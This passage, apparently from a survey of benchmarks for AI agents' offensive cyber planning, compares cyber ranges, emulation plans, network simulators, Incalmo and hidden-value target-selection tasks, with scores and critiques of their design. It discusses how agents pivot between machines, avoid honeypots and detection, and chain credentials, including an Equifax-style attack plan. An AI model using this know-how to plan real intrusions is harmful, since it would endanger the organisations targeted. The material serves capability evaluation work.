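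Modest failure rates compound when an agent has to take two more machines, so the gap is weak evidence of a failure in long-range planning. An agent that succeeds 87 percent of the time on each of two machines takes both about 76 percent of the time, which is roughly Kimi K3's result. The table compares each model's success rate on the first machine with the average success rate on each later machine that would produce its result.

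| Model | Took the first machine | Then took both others | Implied rate per later machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 53.0% | 73% |

All four models did better per machine after the foothold than before it. Selection may explain some of this, because the later figures exclude runs in which the model refused or gave up at the start. Still, there is no evidence here that the agents lost track of what they were doing as the attack went on. Bad target choice also can't explain many of the failures, because the agents already knew which services to attack and how they were vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues note that telling whether later failures came from harder attacks or from poor record-keeping over a long run would require starting every agent from the same foothold,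 which they did not do.

The comparison across matched network sizes comes closer to testing prioritization. From the smallest network to the largest, the share of completed attacks fell by about 10 percentage points for each of the four models. Kimi K3, for example, went from 60.8 to 50.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues' cautious error margins for these drops include zero, although chance would be unlikely to lower four models' results by nearly the same amount. The number of tool calls (commands and other actions) in a typical run changed more, rising by 51 to 74 percent, even though the additional machines were irrelevant and an agent that trusted its list of targets could have ignored most of them. Some of the increase may come from scanning, since a bigger network takes more work to scan however well an agent chooses its targets. The same comparison without the list would be more informative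 about target choice, but Jiang and colleagues do not report it.

AgentCyberRange offers more direct evidence of bad choices. Liu and colleagues read failed runs and found that agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. An experienced tester would have ranked the machines by what they exposed and what further access they might give. In one range, agents were supposed to take over a company wiki, find passwords in it, use them to open the company's code store, and discover a flaw there in another application. They took over the wiki but didn't search it properly. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, did no better.

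To succeed in this case, an agent must recognize that a machine can be valuable for what it contains as well as for where it connects. However, the evaluator's prompt may have discouraged agents from looking closely at a machine's contents. In it, the evaluator advised them to keep moving because "hitting more hosts at user-level usually beats deep root on one host". An agent that followed this advice had a reason not to spend long on a wiki. The evaluator also warned agents not to spend equal effort on decoys. Both instructions supply strategy, which makes it harder to tell whether the score reflects the agents' planning or the evaluator's.

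The agents sometimes chose well. In another range, GPT-5.5 surveyed the outer machines, discarded several unproductive ones, and crossed two internal boundaries with passwords and access it had collected on the way. It then failed to find the login details it needed for the last machine.

### What hints can isolate

Ranges isolate strategy mainly by varying the *hint level*, the amount of information about the network or its weaknesses that the agent receives at the start. If an agent fails without a hint and succeeds with one, it probably failed partly because it lacked that information. AgentCyberRange and RangeBench use similar levels. At the lowest level, the agent receives its starting point and goal. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds specific weaknesses. In AgentCyberRange, these can include known software flaws, misconfigurations and the location of leaked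 passwords. RangeBench gives the target services, their known flaws and any login details the attack requires.

The table gives the best-performing model's results on each benchmark. The two columns measure different things, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| Information at the start | AgentCyberRange: GPT-5.5, average share of tasks solved | RangeBench: Kimi K3, complete attacks |
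|---|---|---|
| Starting point and goal | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| Plus a network map | 32.5% | 20.1% |
| Plus concrete weaknesses | 46.3% | 55.7% |

The map showed agents where the pivot hosts were, but it helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.5 gained less than one point with it, and Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0 to 10.6 percent. In RangeBench, the gains from the map ranged from about two to five points. The agents may have been able to work out the layout themselves, or they may have made poor use of the map. Liu and colleagues lean toward the second explanation for their own results, because the agents still had to connect the hints to particular machines and chain several steps together.

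Hints that named concrete weaknesses helped much more, but this doesn't show that agents could carry out attacks they couldn't plan, because such a hint changes at least three things. Suppose we tell an agent that the law firm's mail server has a particular known flaw. The agent no longer has to find the flaw (*discovery*), and it has learned that the mail server is worth attacking (*choice*). If the flaw has a public name, the model may also remember descriptions of how it works (*technical knowledge*). Jiang and colleagues accept that familiarity with publicly known flaws may account for some of the improvement in RangeBench.

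The way designers build irrelevant machines makes it especially hard to separate finding weaknesses from choosing targets. In AgentCyberRange, the irrelevant machines run services without planted weaknesses, so a hint that lists the weaknesses also shows which machines matter. The hint would help an agent that cannot prioritize as much as one that prioritizes well but is bad at finding flaws. It also saves steps that the agent can use elsewhere.

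The size of the gain also calls for caution because AgentCyberRange appears to have few scored tasks. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 41, so the rise from 31.7 to 46.3 percent is about six more tasks in an average attempt.

A cleaner comparison would vary the route and the weaknesses independently. The evaluator would put real weaknesses on the irrelevant machines as well, so that a full list of weaknesses no longer gave away the route. Some agents would then receive this list, some would receive the names of the machines to take in order, some would receive both and some neither. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

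| | Agent chooses the route | Evaluator supplies the route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds the weaknesses | 20% | 25% |
| Evaluator lists every machine's weaknesses | 50% | 60% |

Here, giving the list of weaknesses to an agent that chooses its own route adds 30 points, and then giving it the route adds another 10. Those 10 points are the best estimate of how many points the agent loses by choosing its own route. The single hint in the existing benchmarks corresponds to the diagonal, from 20 to 60 percent, where the agent gets both the list and the route. 30 of those 40 points come from the list and have nothing to do with the agent's choice of route.

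Even with the list, the agent must still turn each weakness into a working attack. The evaluator could remove this step too by supplying tested tools for every machine, relevant or not. RangeFactory already produces instructions of this kind when it builds its ranges, though Jiang and colleagues withhold them from the agents they test. Harnesses such as Incalmo serve a similar purpose by turning a model's general decisions into technical actions. An agent with tools for every machine mostly has to decide where to go and remember what has happened so far.

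Even this design can miss poor choices if the agent has plenty of time. An agent that tries five useless machines before the right one will score the same as an agent that picks correctly at once, provided both finish before the time limit. A small gain from supplying the route might mean that the agent chooses well, or that it had enough time to recover from bad choices.

### Persistence, noise and giving up

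Ranges with a single authored route generally penalize mistakes too little to test planning. Suppose a range has 20 machines, and an agent needs about 10 steps to find out whether a machine is useful. With 500 steps, it can examine every machine twice and have 100 steps left, so it can find the route by trial and error. With 100 steps, it can examine only half the machines, so it matters which ones it examines first.

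On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets rose, up to the limit of 100 million. More tokens allow both more careful thought and more attempts, and an evaluator can't tell from the number of completed steps which one helped. The evaluator can learn more from the log by counting how often the agent attacked machines off the route, and whether it did so less as it gathered information.

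A range with two working routes would test an agent's choices better than one with a single route. The evaluator could make one route short but heavily monitored and the other long but lightly monitored, then change the objective or the time limit and see whether the agent switches. RangeBench can't currently do this. Its software can describe branching routes, but every attack in the published experiments follows a single route. Zero Energy has no planned route at all, so nobody knows the best one and evaluators can't calculate how much worse the agent's route was.

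The Last Ones does not penalize noise. An agent that set off the mail-server alarm from the bridge example would continue unhindered. AgentCyberRange is more demanding, since its simulated defender can react in some ranges. But its score still counts only the machines taken, and the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth remains an open challenge for current agents. That may be right, but the prompt told the agents to "iterate aggressively" and rewarded them for breadth, so a noisy plan may have been sensible. To find out whether an agent can be quiet, the evaluator has to penalize noise, for example by ending the run when a honeypot records an intruder, and tell the agent about the penalty.

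Ranges are also poor tests of when to give up. Jiang and colleagues kept only ranges that an agent had already solved, so stopping early in RangeBench is always a mistake. GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls per run, compared with 138 to 152 for the other models, and Jiang and colleagues link its low score to stopping early. But an attacker might do well to stop early if another company held the same document behind weaker defenses. A range with one company and one goal, like a capture-the-flag task, doesn't give the agent another target to switch to.

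## Adversary-emulation environments and network simulators

When a range has no planned route, as with Zero Energy, evaluators have nothing to compare the agent's route with. In an adversary-emulation environment, they can compare it with a real attacker's route. In a network simulator, they can sometimes compare it with the best possible route, because the simulated network is simple enough for a computer to find that route.

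### From a threat report to an emulation plan

Adversary emulation usually starts with a published report on an intrusion. Reports describe similar actions in different words, so analysts translate those descriptions into the terms of ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques kept by the American nonprofit research organization MITRE. In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is the attacker's goal in a step, such as obtaining a login, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it.

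Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, use the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, as an example of an attack across several machines. An analyst could turn it into a plan like this:

| What the attackers did | Tactic | What the test network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entered two public web servers through a flaw disclosed two months earlier | Initial access | Web servers with the same flaw |
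| Found logins in plain text on one of the servers | Credential access | A file with working logins |
| Used the logins to take over database servers | Lateral movement | Databases that accept those logins |
| Copied personal data from 48 databases | Exfiltration (taking data out) | Invented records and a way out of the network |

The analyst also has to fill gaps in the report, such as how the attackers searched the server or what they tried without success.

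MITRE's Caldera runs such plans from a library of prepared actions. An evaluator can either fix the order of the actions or let Caldera choose the next one by a rule. Singer and colleagues tried several of these rules on 10 test networks. Caldera had more than 1,000 actions available but made little progress, and it often attacked the machine it was supposed to attack from, so the planning has to come from outside Caldera.

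An emulation plan lets an evaluator measure *fidelity*, meaning how closely an agent's behavior matches the known attacker's. Suppose the score is the share of the four Equifax steps that the agent reproduces. If an agent uses a supplier's account to enter a backup server that holds the same records and copies them from there, only its last step matches. It scores 25 percent, even though its route was shorter than the attacker's and touched fewer machines.

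Fidelity is the right measure for a company that wants to know whether it would notice this particular group. When fidelity is used to measure planning, an agent loses points for improving on the historical plan and may gain them by recalling a famous breach from its training data. An evaluator could check for recall by closing the documented route, or adding a better one, and seeing whether the agent departs from the historical plan.

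Writing plans by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. AURORA uses a language model to interpret threat reports and attack tools, and conventional planning software to put the actions in a workable order. AEGIS generates attack paths for cyber defense exercises. It has full access to the exercise network, so it can test each attack before adding it to a path. Both can produce attacks that work, but these may still be poor choices for an attacker with a particular objective and limited time.

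### State, actions and reward

In a network simulator, machines are only entries in a program's memory. The *state* records which machines the agent has discovered, what it knows about them and what access it has. An *action* might be to scan a machine or try a certain attack on it. The program checks whether the action is possible, often draws a random number to decide whether it works, and updates the state. The *reward* adds points for valuable machines and subtracts points for each action. Two widely used simulators are Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and the open-source NASim. Researchers mostly use them for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward.

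*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (Kampakis, Rovai et al., 2026) includes a NASim network file that shows how little such a network contains. It has five machines, two of which are worth 100 points each, and every action deducts one point. An intruder can reach one of the valuable machines directly from the internet. An attack on that machine's web service works 70 percent of the time, and a second attack, which turns ordinary access into full control, works 90 percent.

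An evaluator can calculate the best average result for this machine. If each attempt is independent, the first attack takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 attempts on average and the second takes 1/0.9 = 1.11. An agent that already knows the network therefore loses 2.54 points on average and keeps about 97.5 of the 100. An agent that keeps 77.5 has lost another 20 points through poor choices or bad luck, and averaging over many runs removes the effect of luck. Many runs are practical because each action is only a short calculation and there are no real machines to start or reset. A complete run in this study took a few hundredths of a second.

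By the same figures, an agent that wastes 20 actions still gets more than three-quarters of the points, so the scoring gives it little reason to plan carefully. A larger penalty for each action or a penalty for being noticed would change that.

### DefenderBench and the NASim study

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) turns CyberBattleSim into a text game for language models. On each move, the model can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, exploit one on another machine, or use a login it has found to connect to a machine. It gets up to 100 moves, and its score is the share of machines it controls at the end, averaged over five runs. The game has two networks: a regular chain of 12 machines, and a less regular layout where the model can't just repeat a pattern.

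| Agent | Chain | Irregular network |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 19.4% | 22.2% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |

Without the random agent as a baseline, o3's 20 percent on the irregular network might look like some planning skill. The score also counts the machine the agent starts on, so an agent that takes over no other machines still gets 8.3 percent on the chain.

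Both models scored perfectly on the chain, but Llama 3.3 needed 26.5 moves on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 50.2. If each of the other 11 machines takes two moves, one to find a login and one to use it, the minimum is 22, so Llama was close to the best possible plan and Claude took more than twice as many moves as necessary. The prompt asked for as few moves as possible, but the number of moves doesn't affect the score. Llama's poor result on the irregular network suggests that it had recognized the chain's repeating pattern and was not a better planner in general.

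The prompt also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to think step by step before each move, GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose from 56.3 to 73.3 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 61.1 to 44.5 percent.

In their August 2026 study, Kampakis and colleagues used NASim to test attack scripts written by a language model. The model read the complete network file and wrote three scripts, each with its own strategy. Each script ran 1,000 times on each of six networks. A script that probed every machine in turn succeeded in 80.0 percent of its runs, and one that went straight for the valuable machines succeeded in 80.9 percent. The best script, which moved through the network in stages and took account of firewalls, succeeded in 94.5 percent. It succeeded in every run on five networks and in 66.7 percent of runs on the sixth. A reinforcement-learning program,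 for which the study reported a single result per network, succeeded on two of the six.

With this many runs, each percentage is precise to within about three points, but 6,000 runs of one script on six networks still test only six planning problems. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because the model that wrote the scripts had the full network file, and the best script treated its starting machines as already compromised. Kampakis and colleagues claim that the scripts were 25,000 to 50,000 times faster, but they compare the time to run a finished script with the time to train the reinforcement-learning program, and leave out the time the model took to write the script.

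The two methods may also have been judged by different definitions of success. The prompt told the model to write code that emulated the network and printed whether the network had been compromised, while the reinforcement-learning program worked directly in NASim. NASim normally counts a run as successful only if the attacker gains full control of every valuable machine. In the printed file, one of these machines runs Linux, but the only listed way to gain full control works on Windows. Nobody could complete the network as printed under NASim's usual rules, yet the best script succeeded in all 1,000 runs and the reinforcement-learning program failed. Kampakis and colleagues blame the program's failures on rewards that came too rarely for it to learn, but for this network, a different definition of success would be a simpler explanation.

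### What abstraction removes

Simulators leave out much of what makes planning hard. The agent chooses from the designer's list of attacks, so it never has to think of one. Defenders are usually simple or absent. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) criticizes CyberBattleSim for an abstract design that limits how realistically defenders can respond. Kampakis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks lack intrusion detection and rate limiting.

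Less obviously, a simulator can also leave out the reason an attack fails. In Mirage, a simulation described in *Coherence by Construction* (2026), an attack works 85 percent of the time on a vulnerable machine and 5 percent of the time on a patched one. If each result is an independent draw, three attacks on vulnerable machines would all fail about once in 300 tries (0.15³). But the DeepSeek-based agent that Unit 42 tracked in May 2026 failed on all three of the vulnerable systems it found. None had the open form that the attack needed, so trying again wouldn't have helped.

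Whether a simulator treats failures as independent matters most for testing when an agent gives up. If failures are independent, an agent is right to repeat a promising attack. On a real network, repeated failure is evidence that something blocks the attack everywhere, and a good planner should look for the cause or move on. An agent trained or selected in a simulator with independent failures could therefore repeat failing attacks for too long. A designer can partly fix this by giving each network hidden conditions that affect several machines, so that a failure on one machine is evidence about the others.

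Some projects combine fast simulation with more realistic tests. CybORG has a simple simulator for training and can also run agents on virtual machines. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) builds its simulation from attack graphs, which map the access or knowledge that makes further steps possible. Its experiments use an emulated network as the target and compare trained agents with simple hand-written rules, including on a task that requires finding and accessing sensitive data. If a hand-written rule does as well as the trained agent, the task probably didn't need much planning.

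### OCCULT and the traces an agent leaves

MITRE's *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, February 2025) was an early attempt to test language models on realistic cyber operations. It presented three prototype tests. One used multiple-choice questions about attackers' techniques, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first model the team had tested to answer more than 90 percent of the hard questions correctly. These questions measure knowledge that a planner needs, but they don't require the model to plan anything.

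Another test gave models invented data about a Windows network and asked questions that BloodHound, a program for mapping attack paths, can answer, so the evaluators could grade the models against BloodHound's answers. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5 percent of the high-value targets, such as administrator accounts, which are valuable because of the access they give. In the bridge example, an administrator's account would be of little use if an ordinary login could open the archive with the bid price.

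In the remaining test, which came closest to testing planning, models acted as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's detailed network simulation. Marissa Dotter, one of OCCULT's developers, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (August 2025) that CyberLayer's output is meant to be indistinguishable from a real terminal's. In one scenario, an agent had to spread to other machines while avoiding detection. The evaluators counted its steps and the *artifacts* it left, meaning traces that a defender could find. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 70B took 8 steps and left 32 artifacts, while Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, took 34 steps and left 200. GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) adds that random actions took 130 steps.

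These numbers come from trade press and should be read with some caution. The two outlets report the same 60 percent score for one model but for different tests, which may be an error. If the CyberLayer counts are right, most of the difference in artifacts comes from the number of steps. Llama left 4 artifacts per step and Command R+ about 5.9. At Llama's rate, Command R+'s 34 steps would have left 136 artifacts, so 104 of its 168 extra artifacts come from taking a longer route and 64 from leaving more artifacts per step. Reporting only the total would mix up poor planning with careless execution. The total also counts all artifacts equally, although one alarm on a monitored server can matter more than 100 lines in a log that nobody reads.

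By August 2025, MITRE's team had connected its simulation to Caldera and BloodHound and was recording models' reasoning, their tool use and the traffic they generated. Dotter and her colleague Gianpaolo Russo planned more models and scenarios, larger automated evaluations and possibly a shared center for testing cyber agents. Singer and colleagues followed up on a preliminary OCCULT case study in which a language model attacked a private network of several machines. They tried a similar approach with 10 models on 10 networks of their own, and it failed every time.

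### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is a more direct attempt to test decisions during an attack. According to Irregular, its designers study a real incident, extract the attacker's decisions and constraints, and turn them into an *attack tree*, a diagram of alternative ways to reach a goal. They then build a new network around the tree so that a model can't rely on having read about the incident. The model can take any branch and doesn't have to copy the original attacker, which avoids much of the fidelity problem.

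In the bridge example, the top of the tree would be the bid price. One branch might lead through the mail server and another straight to the document archive. Each step has preconditions, such as a login that opens the archive. An evaluator can therefore tell a model that chose a bad branch from one that assumed it had access it never gained. The benchmark has three levels:

| Level | What the model faces | How it might look in the bridge example |
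|---|---|---|
| Task | One skill in isolation | Write a program that searches documents for a price |
| Path | A sequence along one branch of the tree | Get from the website to the archive through the mail server |
| Campaign | A full attack with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertainty | Choose a route, and find another after an alarm at the mail server |

A model that passes the task level but fails the path level probably has trouble linking steps. If it passes the path level but fails the campaign level, it most likely struggles to choose among branches and recover from mistakes. However, the levels differ in length as well as in how much choice they involve, so an evaluator would need tasks of similar length to separate the effect of choice from that of length.

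Irregular's obstacles include monitoring tools that respond to the attack and simulated employees who may grow suspicious. Its measures include wrong choices of branch, dead ends, and how far a model departs from the optimal decisions. The designers can calculate the optimal decisions for the tree if they assign odds and penalties to its branches, but a model that finds a good route they overlooked might seem to be making a mistake. Irregular describes choices among routes, logins and machines, but doesn't mention choosing which organization to attack.

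Like Irregular's other test environments, the scenarios are private, which helps keep them out of training data. Irregular says some frontier models have already been tested on the benchmark, but its working draft reports no scores. Irregular admits that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

Irregular also wants to measure how much a model helps a beginner who leaves the planning to it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, suggest that the amount of help is changing. An earlier study by their organization, the research institute RAND, found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance, but they conclude that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

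### Incalmo and where failures arise

When an agent fails, the evaluator usually can't tell whether its plan was bad or it carried out a good plan badly. Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built Incalmo, a harness that separates the two. A language model chooses among five general tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more control over a machine, search for information, and take data out. Ordinary programs carry them out, so the model never has to write the technical commands. Incalmo also keeps a record of the network and an attack graph for the model to consult.

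MHBench, built to test Incalmo, is a set of 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Ten were designed by hand, some based on real attacks, and the other 30 were generated automatically. Each system tested had five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo took at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of the 40 networks. The same model in the best competing harness, where it wrote its own commands, did so in 3.

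A network counted as a success if at least one of five attempts worked, which is a generous standard, but Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. It obtained all the important assets in only 9 networks and at least half in 21. The other harness never obtained more than 24 percent of the important assets. Anthropic has also reported that models using Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 test networks and partly compromised 4 more.

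To see which parts of Incalmo mattered, Singer and colleagues removed or replaced them in turn:

| Version of Incalmo | Networks with a success |
|---|---|
| Complete, with 10 different planning models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Planner can't consult the network record or attack graph | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Planner chooses from 19 prepared low-level actions instead of five general tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
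| A language model carries out all five tasks | 0 of 3 |
| A language model carries out one of the five tasks | Up to 3 of 3, depending on the task |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of failures in execution. The planner stayed the same (Claude Sonnet 3.5), and the attack failed once a language model had to do all the technical work. As in RangeBench, compounding errors could explain much of this, since a model that carried out each of five necessary tasks correctly 60 percent of the time would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time. The models that carried out tasks had only 10 interactions per task, so allowing more might have improved the result.

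The models failed because of poor planning as well as poor technical skill. Singer and colleagues also examined the logs of the competing harness and found that 47 to 90 percent of its commands, depending on the model and network, had nothing to do with any step the attack required. Of the relevant tasks, 6 to 41 percent had incorrect commands. The models could plan in large steps, but when they were given 19 low-level actions instead, they couldn't combine them into a working attack, even though the actions were already written and the models had no commands to get wrong.

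Incalmo also does some of the planning itself. Its five tasks leave the model few ways to waste effort, and the model can use the attack graph to help choose its next step. When the model decides to move to a machine, a program looks for the path and picks the attack. None of the networks had defenders, so trying everything carried no risk. An evaluator who uses a harness like this to test planning should also test a simple rule that uses the same five tasks, such as scanning and attacking every reachable machine. Only the margin by which the model beats that rule is good evidence of its planning.

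Reliable execution made the remaining planning mistakes easier to see. Some planners stopped after finding one valuable asset, although the attack graph would have shown them more. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the planner did not infer that a scan from inside the network could reveal machines that an outside scan had missed. In one run, Claude Haiku 3.5 infected the same 15 web servers twice and lost 35 minutes. A score based on taking at least one asset would not reflect the early stopping or the repeated infections.

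The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have completed whole ranges, so the balance between the two kinds of failure has probably changed. But execution problems remain. In eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* (2026), Tarun Koyalwar, who studied how AI agents make decisions during attack tasks, attributes many of their failures to gaps in execution.

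## Choosing among targets whose value is hidden

Ranges, emulation environments and simulators nearly always put the agent inside one organization's network, so it can't choose a different organization as a better target. A hidden-value task adds that choice by offering several targets of uncertain value and a budget too small to attack them all.

### How to build the task

An evaluator can build a hidden-value task in six steps:

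1. State the objective. The agent needs it to judge what a target is worth.
2. Give each target a hidden value, a chance of success and a cost. The values should follow from the objective, because otherwise the test rewards agents for guessing the designer's preferences.
3. Plant imperfect clues. In the bridge example, a news item might name the law firm that read the contract, and a job advertisement might suggest that the consultancy runs outdated software. The evaluator decides how often each kind of clue misleads.
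4. Add decoys that look worthwhile but earn nothing or carry a penalty.
5. Set a budget that covers some of the targets but not all. Looking at a target should cost something too, so that the agent has to decide how much to learn before it commits.
6. Log each choice, together with what the agent had seen by then.

The evaluator can simulate the attacks and let a random draw decide whether each one works, which keeps technical skill out of the score. On real machines, the chance of success depends on the agent, so the evaluator has to estimate it separately for each agent, for example by giving the agent one target at a time.

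### Regret and the normalized score

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10, can attack each target once, and pays the cost whether or not the attack works.

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 70% | 3 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 90% | 2 | 2.7 |
| D | 8 | 50% | 5 | 4.0 |
| E (decoy) | 0 | Any | 2 | 0 |

The best set of targets that fits the budget is B, C and D. It uses the whole budget and is worth 10.9 points on average. An agent that always chooses the target with the highest face value attacks A and then D. It has 1 unit left, which is too little to attack another target, and its choices are worth 6.0 points.

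This agent's regret, its shortfall from the best choice, is 10.9 − 6.0 = 4.9 points. Regret in points is hard to compare between tasks with different totals, so evaluators can convert the result into a normalized score:

(agent − baseline) / (best − baseline)

The baseline is the result of some simple rule. With the highest-face-value rule as the baseline, four possible choices score as follows:

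| Choice | Expected value | Regret | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 10.9 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| B, D, E | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| A, D | 6.0 | 4.9 | 0 |

The score uses expected values because the points won in a single run depend heavily on luck. The agent that takes A and D wins both one time in ten and gets 18 points, which is more than the maximum from B, C and D combined.

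Scores depend on the choice of baseline. An agent that picks targets at random until no more fit the budget earns 7.37 on average, so the highest-face-value rule is worse than chance here. With random choice as the baseline, choosing A, B and C scores only 0.43, and choosing B, D and E scores 0.24. Reporting only the higher scores from the original baseline makes the same agents look better. Scores can also fall below zero. If attacking the decoy set off an alarm that carried a 3-point penalty, B, D and E would be worth 5.2 and would score −0.16 against the original baseline.

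An agent that could see the first table would need only arithmetic. It could divide each target's expected value by its cost, start with the highest ratio, and arrive at B, C and D. The task tests judgment when the agent has to estimate the numbers from clues.

### What counts as the best choice

A fair score compares the agent with the best policy given the clues, not with someone who can see the hidden values. Suppose the evaluator disguises decoy E to look exactly like D, including a cost of 5, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. Someone who saw the hidden values would still pick B, C and D for 10.9. The agent can take A, B and C for 8.9, or B, C and one of the two lookalikes for an expected 4.2 + 2.7 + 0.5 × 4.0, also 8.9. No policy does better on this evidence, so an evaluator who used 10.9 as the best score would record a regret of 2.0 even though the agent made no mistake.

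If the agent is also given a clue that points to the real D 80 percent of the time, following it makes the third target worth 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 and the whole set worth 10.1. An agent that still takes A, B and C now has a genuine regret of 1.2. The evaluator can calculate these figures because they chose the clue's error rate. The agent must also be told that rate or be able to learn it, because otherwise the benchmark relies on knowledge the agent lacks.

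In larger tasks, the best policy may be too hard to calculate, but a scripted rule that sees the same evidence as the agent is a useful substitute. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) used several such rules in Wellocate, a simulated laboratory campaign with much the same structure as a hidden-value task. Each of 160,000 candidates has a hidden quality. The agent gets 60 measurements, each with a small random error, and then nominates one candidate.

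In the artificial version of Wellocate, the best candidate is worth 8.76 and the agent starts out knowing one worth 6.87. DeepSeek V3.1 made the best final picks of the five models tested, averaging 7.76. On a scale where the starting candidate scores 0 and the hidden best scores 1, that is 0.47. A scripted rule that fitted a simple statistical model to its own readings averaged only 7.93, and if that average is scored as 1 instead, DeepSeek scores 0.84. The second score is fairer, but a very good agent could score above 1 because the rule may not be the best possible policy.

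All five models also did worse than a cruder rule, which averaged 7.87 by re-testing its best candidate and guessing at similar ones. Karim and Keon tuned that rule after the runs, an advantage the models didn't have. On one of the two real protein datasets, the cruder rule did slightly better than a rule with extra information about which candidates worked at all, so a better-informed rule doesn't necessarily give the highest achievable score.

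### Looking around and committing

An agent can lose points by never finding the good targets, or by finding them and nominating a worse one. Karim and Keon divide the shortfall into *exploration loss*, the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured, and *selection loss*, the gap between the best one measured and the one the agent nominated.

In the artificial version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost equally good final picks, worth 7.70 and 7.69, so regret alone would not distinguish them. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 94 percent of its measurements to re-test candidates. It chose almost perfectly among those it had tried, but it had tried too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested only 14 percent of the time and often trusted a single lucky reading, which gave it a selection loss of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the cruder rule. In a cyber campaign, Gemini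 2.5 Flash's habit would be like repeatedly scanning one promising company, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be like attacking a company because of one job advertisement.

Karim and Keon then gave the three models that re-tested most a list of untried candidates. All three re-tested less, and on real protein data two of them picked much better candidates. Giving the models a summary of their own readings barely changed how much they re-tested. These models seem to have run short of new candidates worth trying. An evaluator who gives an agent a list of possible targets in a cyber test may hide the same weakness. If finding targets is part of the skill being tested, the agent should have to build the list itself.

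JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also found that models explore too little. In *Failing to Explore*, they gave models three interactive tasks with a limited budget of moves. The models often did significantly worse than simple rules that explore first and then use what they found, and larger budgets helped only weakly. Splitting a fixed budget among several parallel runs improved the results, although in theory it should not have helped on these tasks. A harness that splits an agent's budget among copies could therefore raise the agent's score without improving the model's judgment.

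*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exploration from later performance in another way. Agents explored simulated environments without a task, and the researchers measured the share of predefined checkpoints each agent discovered. One fixed model then did the actual tasks using each explorer's findings, so any difference in success came from the exploration. In a cyber test, an evaluator could similarly have each agent do reconnaissance and write notes, then give each set of notes to the same second agent to choose targets.

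### Decoys and discrimination

Decoys measure *discrimination*, the ability to tell a worthwhile target from one that only looks worthwhile. The evaluator has to score both the decoys an agent attacks and the real targets it wrongly rejects, because an agent that distrusts everything attacks no decoys. In the five-target example, an agent loses 2.0 points if it rejects D as a suspected decoy and takes A instead, and 2.7 points if it attacks E instead of C. In AgentCyberRange, by contrast, agents lost no points for triggering a honeypot.

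A model may also ignore decoys because a real target is easy to find. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a small model on a mock records service with a real weakness and several decoys. In one run with fixed decoys and one with decoys that adapted, the model ignored them all and exported the protected records after six requests. It had found a working route almost immediately and had no reason to look further, so these runs are weak evidence that it recognized the decoys.

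Ghifiardi next replaced the leaked password-like key with a fake one that triggered an alarm. A second, smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. The model and instructions changed along with the decoy's position, so the two results don't isolate the effect of position. Still, they suggest that a decoy off to the side may mostly measure whether the agent needed to look there.

Weak agents can appear to be good at telling decoys from real targets. In one of Ghifiardi's group trials, none of the five attacking agents attacked the decoy, but they had averaged only about five turns when time ran out. An evaluator can check for this problem by replacing the decoy with a similar real target in some runs. If the agent doesn't attack that either, its avoidance of the decoy is little evidence that it recognized the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare,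 a system that lured agents into a decoy, and reports no break-ins to the real target on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. An evaluator can't interpret that result without knowing how often the same agents break into the real target when there is no decoy.

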